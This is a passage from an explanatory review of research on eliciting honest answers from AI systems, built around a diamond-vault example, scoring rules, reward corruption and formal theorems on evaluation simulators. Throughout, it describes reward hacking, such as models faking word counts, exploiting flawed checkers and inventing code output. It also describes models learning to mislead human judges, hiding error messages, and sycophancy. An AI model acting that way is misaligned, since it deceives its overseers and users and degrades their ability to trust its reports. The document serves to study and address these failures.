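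In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain how this can work even when the model can fool the judge. If a false account gets past the judge half the time, honesty is still the better strategy as long as the judge can verify an honest confession more than half the time. They expect that to be common, because a model that has cheated can usually show how, and checking one specific admission is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

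In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with particular numbers of words. It learned to put false word counts, such as "(12)", after its sentences, which fooled a judge that was poor at counting. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. The judge could check a confession when it pointed to a particular sentence.

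This is encouraging for cases where the evaluator has the evidence but lacks the skill to interpret it. The judge could already see the sentences. In the vault, an agent could confess that the floor sensor reads "gone", but a judge who sees only the camera picture could not verify this. OpenAI's account assumes that a truthful report with evidence is generally easier to produce than a false story that can pass the judge, but here the false story is just the word "present", which the picture supports. Even if the agent adds an explanation, the reward still depends only on the answer and what the judge can observe. The confession would help if it included a sensor record that the judge could confirm was genuine, because the judge could then observe the floor reading.

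### Scoring rules need the outcome

Forecasting is a more promising precedent because forecasts can be scored with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. One example is the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome.

To see why it works, let $y$ be 1 if the diamond is present and 0 if it is gone. The agent reports a probability $q$ that it is present and receives a reward of $-(q - y)^2$. If its real probability is $p$, its expected reward is

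$$-\left[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\right],$$

which is highest when $q = p$. The agent does best to report exactly what it believes, although nobody has looked inside it.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) uses this idea to train language models to state their confidence. An answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and the reward is this score minus the squared difference between the score and the stated confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its real confidence in it.

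Not every proper scoring rule works in this combination. With the logarithmic score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about $-0.31$ on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

On a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell to 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong training. The proportion of correct answers was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. But the reward compared every answer with a known correct one. In the vault, the developers do not know $y$, so they cannot calculate the reward.

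They could try to average the Brier score over their own uncertainty. When the picture shows a diamond, this gives

$$-\left[\,0.968(1-q)^2 + 0.032\,q^2\,\right],$$

and the best report is $q = 0.968$. An agent that knew the diamond was gone would score about $-0.97$ for honestly reporting 0, and about $-0.03$ for reporting 0.968. The developers would be paying it to repeat their own probability back to them.

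Economists have found other ways to get people to reveal private information. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. The auctioneer does not need to know that value. But this works because the bidder already wants the object and the auctioneer hands it over. ELK differs, as Friedl and colleagues point out, because training shapes what the agent pursues and nobody rewards its answers afterwards. Some schemes pay people for agreeing with one another's reports, so nobody needs to know the outcome, but this rewards agreement instead of truth.

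### Asking for the most likely value

ELK asks for a single answer rather than a probability, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that this creates another difficulty. An honest answer is the value the agent considers most likely, which statisticians call the *mode*. Friedl and colleagues cite Heinrich's *The mode functional is not elicitable* (2014) as showing that no scoring rule elicits the mode, but this is true only for some kinds of quantity.

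Heinrich's result concerns quantities on a continuous scale, such as a temperature measured with unlimited precision. It does not apply to discrete variables, which have separate possible values such as "present" and "gone". Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, explain that an ordinary right-or-wrong score does elicit the most likely value in that case, and is essentially the only score that does. Friedl and colleagues use discrete variables in their formal framework, so a rule that scores a true answer 1 and a false answer 0 is enough to elicit honest answers whenever the evaluator sees the outcome.

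On a continuous scale, the chance of naming the exact value is zero, so a right-or-wrong score would give every answer the same expected reward. Heinrich proved that no other score works either, using distributions with a very narrow peak, which can contain too little probability to affect the expected score much. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler showed that the problem remains even for smooth distributions with only one peak. Roughly, they compare two nearly flat distributions over the same range, one with a slight peak on the left and the other with one on the right. As the peaks get lower, the two distributions become almost the same, and so do the expected scores of any particular answer under them. Yet a suitable score would have to keep favouring the left-hand answer for the first distribution and the right-hand answer for the second. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler used this to show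 that the score could not distinguish between answers at all.

Developers can usually avoid this by asking for the temperature to the nearest degree. They can also accept any answer within a fixed margin of the true value. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) explains that the second method elicits the most probable interval of that width. Both methods still require someone to know the temperature.

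### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved an earlier result with much the same structure in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They considered an agent that moves between states of the world, each with a *true reward* between 0 and 1. The agent receives an *observed reward*, which may differ from the true one because of a faulty sensor, a programming error or a mistaken supervisor. In one real example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling to hit the same targets, but lost every race.

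Their theorem assumes that any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption are possible. Each possible world therefore has a mirror image, in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards as before. What is good in the first world is bad in the second, but the agent cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both.

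Suppose the agent runs for 100 steps in a world where the best policy earns 100 points of true reward and the worst earns 0. If the agent earns 80 points in this world, it earns 20 in the mirror image. The best policy for each world would earn 100 there, so the agent falls short by 20 points in the first world and 80 in the second. However it behaves, the two shortfalls add up to 100, so at least one must be 50 or more. Everitt and colleagues proved that, in general, any policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

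Suppose the vault's camera shows a diamond, the floor sensor reads "gone", and the developers give the agent 1 point for answering "present". That score is accurate if the developers want the agent to describe what the picture suggests, but corrupted if they want to know about the diamond itself. The agent receives the same reward either way, so although it knows the diamond is gone, it cannot learn from the reward that "gone" is the answer the developers want.

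Friedl and colleagues locate the problem one step earlier, in what the developers can put into the calculation. In 2017, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues showed that an agent cannot simply correct for corrupted rewards by treating its rewards as evidence of what the developers really want. They tested this idea under more favourable assumptions, with a limit on the number of corrupted states and plenty of good states for the agent to find. In their examples, an agent that tried to maximise the true reward still did almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupted, it could lose 0.9 points per step out of a possible 1.

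They also found conditions under which the agent can learn the true rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if a corrupted state shows a falsely high reward, the agent has no other evidence to correct it. Suppose instead that the agent can learn about each state from several others, and that at most $q$ states give corrupted reports. It can then find a state's true reward from the report of a state known to be safe, or from the reports of more than $2q$ states, since most of those reports must be correct.

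For the vault, this suggests installing three cameras if a thief can tamper with only one of them. This works only if the limit on corruption holds. A good enough replica would look like the diamond from all three angles, so the majority would be wrong.

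## Finding which answers are rewarded when the evaluator makes mistakes

Once developers have an objective they can compute, they can work out which policy earns the most reward. Training pushes the agent towards that policy, whether or not the developers intended it. That policy is easiest to work out when the evaluator always sees the truth.

### When the evaluator sees the truth

If an infallible video review checks every call a football referee makes, he does best by calling what he believes, even though he is sometimes wrong. If each correct call earns one point and his linesmen are right 99% of the time, he expects 0.99 points for repeating their report and 0.01 for overruling it. Repeating their reports will lose him the point about once in a hundred calls, but he cannot tell in advance which report will be wrong.

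The suspicious referee thinks someone has bribed his linesmen, who are in fact perfectly accurate. He too expects to earn the most by calling what he believes, but he will earn less than he expects. Each review that confirms the linesmen's call is evidence against his suspicion, so a referee who was good at earning this reward would have learned to trust them.

Friedl and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 4.1. If an agent is capable enough and its observations settle the fact in question, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The theorem has four main conditions:

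- The fact is knowable for the agent. The referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time does not meet this condition.
- The agent earns close to the maximum reward under a wide range of distribution shifts, and not only in the situations it trained on.
- The best policy depends on how situations arise. If one policy were best under every shift, an agent could follow it without learning how the world works.
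- The answer affects the reward directly and changes nothing else that the reward depends on. An agent whose answer might persuade a guard to move the diamond is outside the theorem.

Even with these conditions, the theorem holds for almost all environments rather than all of them.

The proof builds on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent can perform almost optimally under many shifts only if it has an almost accurate model of the world. Let $\delta$ be the most reward that the agent gives up compared with the best policy. Its probabilities then differ from the correct ones by at most some multiple of $\delta$. If the observations $o$ settle the fact, the correct probability of the true value $y^*$ is 1, so

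$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y^* \mid o) \;\ge\; 1 - C\delta,$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the environment. Once $C\delta$ is below one half, the agent considers the true value more probable than any other, and reporting it is both honest and truthful.

The floor sensor shows conclusively whether the diamond is in the vault, so if developers could check every answer, they would only need to reward the true ones. A capable agent would trust the sensor and report what it shows. Problems arise when the evaluator has to guess whether an answer is true.

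### Random mistakes and learnable mistakes

Let $E$ be the evaluator's verdict, the value it takes to be correct, and suppose that an answer receives 1 point if it matches $E$ and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected reward for the answer $d$ is then $\Pr_A(E = d \mid o)$, so the most probable verdict has the highest expected reward. The honest answer is the most probable value of the variable, and it maximizes expected reward as long as it is also the most probable verdict.

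Some mistakes leave them the same. Imagine an evaluator who can see the diamond but sometimes presses the wrong button. They accept a false answer with probability $\rho^+$ and reject a true one with probability $\rho^-$, and nothing else about the case affects these slips. If the agent thinks an answer has probability $p$ of being true, it expects to earn

$$p(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\rho^+ \;=\; \rho^+ + p\,(1-\rho^+-\rho^-).$$

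As long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, the expected reward increases with $p$, so the agent still does best by giving the answer it considers most probable. If both rates are 20%, a true answer earns 0.8 points on average and a false one 0.2, so the errors weaken the incentive but do not reverse it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, makes the same distinction between random errors and systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. Only systematic errors follow a pattern that a policy can learn to exploit or avoid.

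Friedl and colleagues say that the evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, in some training situation, the most probable verdict given the agent's observations differs from the most probable value of the variable. Both probabilities come from a correct model of the world, so a mistake can be learnable before any agent has learned it.

The same error can be random or learnable depending on what the agent sees. In the vault example, the evaluator makes the same 30 errors in 1,000 cases whether the agent answers before the camera takes its picture or after seeing the picture. In the first case, the agent can predict only that the camera will miss 30% of thefts, not which ones. When the floor sensor reads "gone", "gone" is still the more likely verdict, so the honest answer is more likely to be rewarded. In the second case, the agent can tell which thefts the camera has missed, so it can learn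 the errors.

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Such an agent is an evaluation simulator, meaning that it gives the answers the evaluator would judge true.

When the most probable verdict, $y_E$, differs from the most probable value, $y^*$, the best answer is $y_E$, because the reward is for matching the verdict. A robustly capable agent always gives the best answer, so it says $y_E$. It also has an accurate model of the world, so it considers $y^*$ more probable, which means it has said something it does not believe.

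Friedl and colleagues use the detailed version of Theorem 4.1 to show that the agent believes $y^*$. That version assumes that the fact is knowable for the agent, but their statement of Theorem 5.1 omits this assumption. The assumption holds in the vault because of the floor sensor. Where it fails, the conclusion should still follow if the agent's model is exactly right, since the value the agent considers most probable would then also be the most probable under the correct model.

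The theorem also describes agents that earn the maximum possible reward, and real training usually stops short of that. It shows which answers the training objective favors, but not how strongly it favors them. If only one case in a million involved a learnable mistake, an honest agent would lose one point in a million, and the learning algorithm might never remove so small a loss.

### What honesty costs in the vault

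In the vault example, the evaluator's best guess is "present" when the camera shows a diamond and "gone" when it shows an empty pedestal. Suppose that over 1,000 cases, one agent always agrees with the camera and another always reports the floor sensor's reading.

| Policy | Points from the evaluator | True answers | Concealed thefts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the camera | 1,000 | 970 | 0 of 30 |
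| Report the floor sensor | 970 | 1,000 | 30 of 30 |

An agent that always agrees with the camera scores 100%, while an honest agent scores 97%. The honest agent loses points only when it reports concealed thefts, which the developers built the system to catch but could not have found by looking at the picture.

Adding random mistakes would not help. If the evaluator pressed the wrong button in 10% of cases, the agent that agreed with the camera would earn 900 points on average, and the honest agent would earn 876 points.

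Without the floor sensor, the agent sees only the picture. When the picture shows a diamond, the agent's best guess is "present", with a probability of 96.8%. Its honest answer now always matches the evaluator's verdict, so the two policies give the same answers. Both score 1,000 points and give 970 true answers. The evaluator is still wrong about 30 thefts, but the agent is not being dishonest about them because it makes the same mistakes.

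The change from honest to dishonest does not happen as soon as the agent gets a sensor. Suppose the sensor is right 90% of the time, whether or not the diamond is there. If the picture shows a diamond and the sensor reads "gone", the probability of a theft is

$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.9}{0.03 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \;\approx\; 23\%.$$

The agent's best guess is still "present", so agreeing with the camera is honest. An honest agent disagrees with the camera only if the sensor is more than about 96.8% accurate. With a sensor that is right 99% of the time, the probability of a theft when the sensor indicates one rises to 77%. An honest agent then says "gone" in about 39 of the 930 cases where the camera shows a diamond, and loses a point each time.

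Developers could easily miss this. They might try an objective on a weak model and find that it answers honestly, because it knows no more than they do. If they then used the same objective to train a model that can tell when they are wrong, honest answers would no longer get the highest reward.

### How many errors training can tolerate

Christiano and colleagues reached much the same conclusion informally in 2021. If people write the training labels, an agent that copies people will match those labels perfectly, including the wrong ones. Any systematic error could therefore give this agent, which they call the human simulator, a lower loss than an agent that translates its own picture of the world into human terms. They wrote that avoiding this requires, in some sense, "zero systematic error". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, had already treated this problem as a central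 obstacle for sufficiently powerful AI.

Christiano and colleagues nevertheless treated label errors as a secondary problem in their report. They saw many promising ways to remove or tolerate errors, and they thought training might produce a human simulator even if every label were correct. They also expected that a training strategy that favoured honest agents when the labels were perfect would still favour them when a small enough fraction of the labels were wrong. This is compatible with Theorem 5.1, which applies to agents that have reached the maximum possible score.

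They suggested several remedies, and the vault is a useful test of each.

Developers could use a more lenient loss that shows a person two answers and penalises one only if it is clearly worse, rather than training the agent to match the person's answer. This would protect honest answers whenever people were unsure. In the vault, developers who remembered that 3.2% of the diamonds on camera are not really there would have to stop penalising "gone". An honest agent would then avoid the penalty, but training would not favour its honesty, because "present" would also go unpenalised.

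The developers could also train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong. The person would often make no judgement as a result, which is fine if enough confident judgements remain. Christiano and colleagues thought this might achieve an error rate of about one in a billion, although they conceded that a sophisticated AI may be able to make people doubt anything. In the vault example, a critic could mention replicas and camera tampering, but the developers still couldn't tell which pictures were affected.

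A third idea is to help the agent learn from fewer labels. An agent that learns from 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, but the vault's evaluator would make about 300 errors in that many cases. More efficient learning methods might also favour the human simulator, for instance by letting the agent reuse what the predictor has already learned about people.

Finally, developers could look for the few examples that most influence whether the agent turns out honest, and relabel them carefully or throw them out. This works when closer inspection would reveal the mistake. In the vault, the 30 pictures that hide a theft look just like the other 900, so someone would have to go and check the diamond.

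All these remedies aim to make errors rarer or less influential. A more recent experiment suggests that the kind of error can matter more than the number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They knew the correct answers, so they could introduce specific faults into the checker that gave the rewards and measure the models' real accuracy throughout.

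Randomly accepting 20% of wrong answers, or rejecting 50% of right ones, slowed training but made little difference to the final accuracy. So did rejecting correct answers written in a particular mathematical format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers in a predictable way was much more harmful:

- When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer after about 50 training steps. Accuracy then stopped improving.
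- When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also levelled off below what accurate checking achieved.
- When the magic word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The models learned to write Python-like code and then make up its output.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much accuracy would suffer. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the models learned to produce the wrong answers it would accept. Egashira and colleagues also found that one pattern of errors caused a collapse, while another with a strictly higher error rate caused only a plateau.

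The vault resembles the harmful cases more than the harmless ones. A model whose correct sum was rejected because of its format could earn full marks by writing the same number another way, but an agent that knows about a concealed theft cannot truthfully reword "gone" to match a verdict of "present". However, the experiment tested accuracy rather than honesty, and a model that has unlearned arithmetic may have no correct belief left to misreport.

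### Human feedback on events people only partly see

In these examples, the agent can only answer questions. Many AI systems also act, and their actions can change what people see. Lang and colleagues studied RLHF in this situation and found two ways it can go wrong.

Let $J$ be how well a policy really does on average, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ how well a person believes it does, judging from what they see. People overestimate some attempts and underestimate others. If $\bar{E}^+$ is the average overestimate and $\bar{E}^-$ the average underestimate, then

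$$J_{\text{obs}} \;=\; J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-.$$

RLHF pushes towards a high $J_{\text{obs}}$. One way to raise it is to increase the evaluator's overestimates, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. In their example, a software assistant does this by hiding the error messages from a failed installation.

The other failure is *overjustification*, where a policy reduces the underestimates at the expense of doing the job well. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting taking an advisor through last week's work in detail. The advisor would be better informed, but it would be more useful to explain the work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. In their software example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the user is too suspicious of silence, training rewards the assistant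 for printing a long log that the user doesn't want to read.

They proved that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF's preferred policy is not truly optimal and a truly optimal policy is not one RLHF prefers. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees. The result follows from the equation. RLHF's policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the optimal policy but a lower $J$, so its difference $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be larger. This means that the overestimates have gone up, the underestimates have gone down, or both.

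In the vault, the developers overestimate some answers and underestimate others. Suppose that every true answer is worth 1 point, and that the developers value each answer at its probability of being true. Over 1,000 cases, the honest agent earns 1,000 points but appears to earn about 942. The agent that agrees with the camera earns 970 points and appears to earn the same. It gains about 29 points from overestimates by saying "present" during concealed thefts, while the honest agent gains none. It also loses only about 29 points to underestimates, compared with about 58 for the honest agent, because it never gives a true answer that the developers would find hard to believe.

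Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for the person's limited view. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the simulated person's exact beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation looked the same to the person whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the person's choices could not show how much they would have minded the suppression. Knowing how an evaluator goes wrong doesn't help if their judgements don't contain the missing information.

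### An experiment on misleading human judges, and its problems

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on whether ordinary training has this effect. People judged a language model's answers from before and after RLHF, under time limits that made the judges likely to make mistakes.

In one task, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model trained on human judgements, either of similar arguments or of general chatbot replies. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote short programs. Its reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests of their own. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked.

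| Task and source of the reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong answers people approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were barely more correct than before. The models had learned to invent convincing evidence for wrong answers and to write hard-to-read programs that passed people's tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version. When Wen and colleagues trained on real correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

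In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the story task behind these results, which had looked like strong evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not determine which answer was right. The model being trained was given only a short opening section of the story, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question.

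Chandna and colleagues repeated the version that used general chatbot preferences, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

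The lead author of the original study told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full story either. They replied that those judges had other help in checking the arguments. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study or rerun the programming task. They found that the code for that task had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

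The criticism seems right, and the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how much a well-run training process would mislead people. The flawed version still shows what happens when the evaluator lacks the relevant facts. A reward model that has not read the story can reward an argument only for sounding good. But the model being trained usually lacked the facts too, so it was mostly bluffing rather than hiding something it knew. The story task therefore provides little evidence about an agent that detects a theft and hides it.

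### Evidence from newer models

Chandna and colleagues accept that the general incentive exists, and say it has already misled people in commercial systems, where the feedback came from users rather than hired annotators. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become so flattering that people could not rely on it.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) discusses this episode alongside research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In one large set of human judgements, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. This is a fairly clear example of a learnable mistake, because users often reveal their beliefs in the question and a model can use them to predict which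 answer people are likely to prefer.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why models back down when someone questions a correct answer. If people mostly asked a model to reconsider when its first answer was poor, the model could learn to treat any challenge as a sign of error. This is an interpretation, because the researchers could not examine the models' internals. They also note that giving in to pressure and correcting a real mistake look the same from outside.

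The incentive to satisfy a mistaken evaluator therefore persists, but its strength in the most capable current models is uncertain. Egashira and colleagues used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and sycophancy is clearest on questions whose answers somebody already knows. A more direct test would be to give a current model facts that its judges lack, train it on their verdicts, and have someone who knows those facts count how often the model reports them.

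## Training only on questions the evaluator gets right

If an evaluator's learnable mistakes reward dishonesty, developers could train the agent only on easy questions, where the evaluator scores every answer correctly, and hope that the agent's honesty carries over to hard ones.

In the vault, the developers are certain of the answer only in the 70 cases in 1,000 where the camera shows an empty pedestal. An agent trained only on those cases could answer every question correctly by always saying "gone". The developers also need cases where they can be sure the diamond is present, so they have to change the situations that arise in training. Christiano and colleagues suggested letting a weaker AI operate the SmartVault while the developers collect training data. If it tampered with the camera, it would do so clumsily enough for people to notice.

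Suppose the developers of the small vault manage something similar. The diamond is still gone in 10% of training cases, but the camera's picture now always shows that it is missing. Once the vault is in use, better thieves fool the camera 90% of the time.

| Over 1,000 cases | Training, no thefts concealed | Use, 90% of thefts concealed |
|---|---|---|
| True answers from an agent that reports the floor sensor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
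| True answers from an agent that agrees with the camera | 1,000 | 910 |
| Thefts the first agent reports | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Thefts the second agent reports | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Both agents score 100% in training, but in use the agent that agrees with the camera misses 90% of the thefts. It is still right in 91% of cases, because usually nobody has stolen anything. The developers would have trouble noticing the failure, because they would see an empty pedestal in 10 of every 1,000 cases instead of 100 and might conclude that theft had become rarer.

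The training data never include a picture of a diamond together with a floor reading of "gone". The training score therefore does not constrain the agent's answer in that situation, which is the one the developers care about most.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues worked through the same problem for an AI with a much richer picture of the world. They assumed that the SmartVault's predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a graph in which each variable's probability depends on the variables with arrows into it. A variable might be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as detailed as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the known variables, which are the footage so far and the planned actions. It then works out the probabilities of all the others, a process called inference, and reads off its forecast of the next footage.

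The people who label the training data have their own Bayes net. They infer the net's other variables from the footage and the actions, then answer each question using the variables the question is about.

The developers then train a *reporter*, a question-answering part that can use everything the predictor has worked out. Suppose a thief has hung a screen in front of the camera, and someone asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, works like this:

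1. It takes the probabilities that the predictor has already worked out, including those that reflect the screen and the theft.
2. It converts them into values for the variables in the person's net, using a fixed rule for each variable.
3. It answers "no" from the variables that a person would use for this question.

The *human simulator* differs in the first two steps:

1. It takes only the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted footage.
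2. It carries out the inference that a person would carry out after seeing them, and so arrives at what that person would believe.
3. It answers "yes" from the same variables.

When people understand what happened, their beliefs about it are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers. The reporters therefore have identical loss on a training set of such cases.

A real network is unlikely to reason with one tidy Bayes net, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a training strategy that works however the AI thinks, so they counted any possible case where a strategy fails as a reason to reject it. They also thought it would be odd for a strategy to succeed with a messy predictor and fail with a simple one. This is a reasonable way to look for a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a strategy would fail in practice.

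### The formal result

Friedl and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem and illustrate it with an agent that learns to say whether a piece of code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Every label in training is right. Later the agent has to judge code deliberately written with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The training data fit equally well with an agent that predicts whether code is correct and one that predicts what the engineer would say.

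Let $U$ be the training objective and $\tilde{U}$ another objective, and let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of distributions that the developers can use for training. The training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between the two objectives if, for every distribution $\sigma$ in $\mathcal{S}$, exactly the same policies are best for both:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde{U}].$$

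The objectives *substantially diverge* if, under some other distribution, every policy that is best for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly on $U$. In the vault example, $U$ could give a point for correctly answering whether the diamond is there, and $\tilde{U}$ could give a point for an answer that matches what the camera shows. If no theft fools the camera, the same policies are best for both. If thieves always took the diamond and fooled the camera, the best policy for $\tilde{U}$ would earn nothing on $U$.

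Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may produce any agent that behaves optimally on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde{U}$, the strategy may produce an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ in new situations. The proof uses an agent that always does what is best for $\tilde{U}$. Because of the ambiguity, this agent also does what is best for $U$ throughout training, so the strategy may produce it. Outside training, it does very badly on $U$.

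Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under another distribution. Rewarding true answers and rewarding answers that match the evaluator's verdict then favour the same policies in training but different ones under the other distribution. A strategy that is *indifferent* between agents that do equally well in training may therefore produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Under Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, but that theorem applies only if the evaluator makes mistakes in training.

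The word "may" is in the theorem's premise as well as its conclusion. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. They prove that the evaluation simulator is among the agents with perfect training behaviour, so developers who cannot rule out any of those agents cannot rule out the simulator. The proof does not show that training will produce the simulator, or how often. The theorem holds whether the simulator appears in half of all training runs or in one run in a billion.

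In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues claim more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Their proof supports this only under the condition of indifference, which they restore in their conclusion. Because indifference depends on what developers know, evidence about which of several equally good solutions learning algorithms tend to find could mean that the theorem doesn't apply to a particular strategy.

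### Why training might favour honesty

Many different networks fit any training set, but gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its loss, reaches some of them far more readily than others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence of a *simplicity bias*. Networks tend to fit simpler functions earlier in training, and a network with randomly chosen parameters is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one.

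Answering honestly could well be simpler than simulating the engineer. A model that can write complicated code presumably already represents whether code does what the user asked for. To answer honestly, it only needs to find that representation and put it into words. To simulate the engineer, it needs a second model, of which faults the engineer would notice, and has to use that model even when it already has the answer. On this view, training on easy questions only has to teach the model which of its existing representations people are asking about, and doesn't have to teach it anything about hard questions. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues give this as their reason for hoping that a weak supervisor can bring out the knowledge of a much stronger model (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). Christiano and colleagues also found it plausible at first sight that a reporter would generalise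 in this way.

This is a strong argument, but the small vault example can't test it, because copying the floor sensor and copying the picture are equally simple there. In a real system, the evaluator might be a person with a lifetime of beliefs, who would be hard to simulate, or an automatic checker with one crude rule, which would be easy to simulate.

Harris and colleagues also point to errors that a bias towards simple rules does not remove. Agreeing with the user is a very simple rule, and if raters like agreement, it fits much of the feedback, so the bias favours this mistake. Training only on questions that the evaluator gets right would remove the extra reward for agreeing, but the rule would still fit any training cases in which the user was right.

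### Penalising the simulator

Developers can add a penalty to the training loss for some feature that a simulator has and a translator lacks. If both answer every training question correctly, training should favour whichever has the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues tried several such features and found a counterexample to each.

Standard techniques that discourage complexity, such as stopping training early or pushing a network's parameters towards zero, could favor a direct translator over a human simulator. A simulator must contain the person's whole picture of the world and a way of reasoning with it, while a translator needs only the rules that convert the predictor's variables into human concepts. Developers could go further and train a separate reporter for a single question, so that a translator would need the rules for only a few concepts but a simulator would still need nearly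 everything.

However, the complexity of simulating a person stays fixed as the AI grows, while the complexity of translation may not. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the translation is fairly short. The translation gets longer if the predictor uses molecules, then atoms, then fields, and at some point it could become more complicated than a model of the person. A complexity penalty could therefore favour honest answers from a small model and dishonest answers from a larger one, even if both score perfectly in training.

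To answer even one question, a human simulator has to spend computation time simulating a person's reasoning about the whole scene. A translator can instead look up what the predictor has already computed, but this is slow too if the predictor's net has $10^{13}$ variables and most questions depend on a great many of them.

Here the translator has an advantage that may grow with the AI. A good simulator has to do its best at a person's inference problems, some of which are extremely hard, while the translator can reuse the predictor's work. This advantage disappears if the training questions never require hard inference, or if neither reporter can answer the hard ones. For instance, the predictor might also be unable to read an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly chosen set of questions would make translation faster, and they thought this idea was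 much more promising than their earlier ones.

**Dependence on late-computed variables.** The predictor works out what happens in the room before it works out the footage. A simulator needs the footage, so developers could penalise a reporter according to how much computation the predictor must do before the reporter has what it needs. They would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat all the work itself.

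Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen rips. Asked whether the diamond is still there, a translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but a simulator has to wait for the rip because what a person would conclude depends on it.

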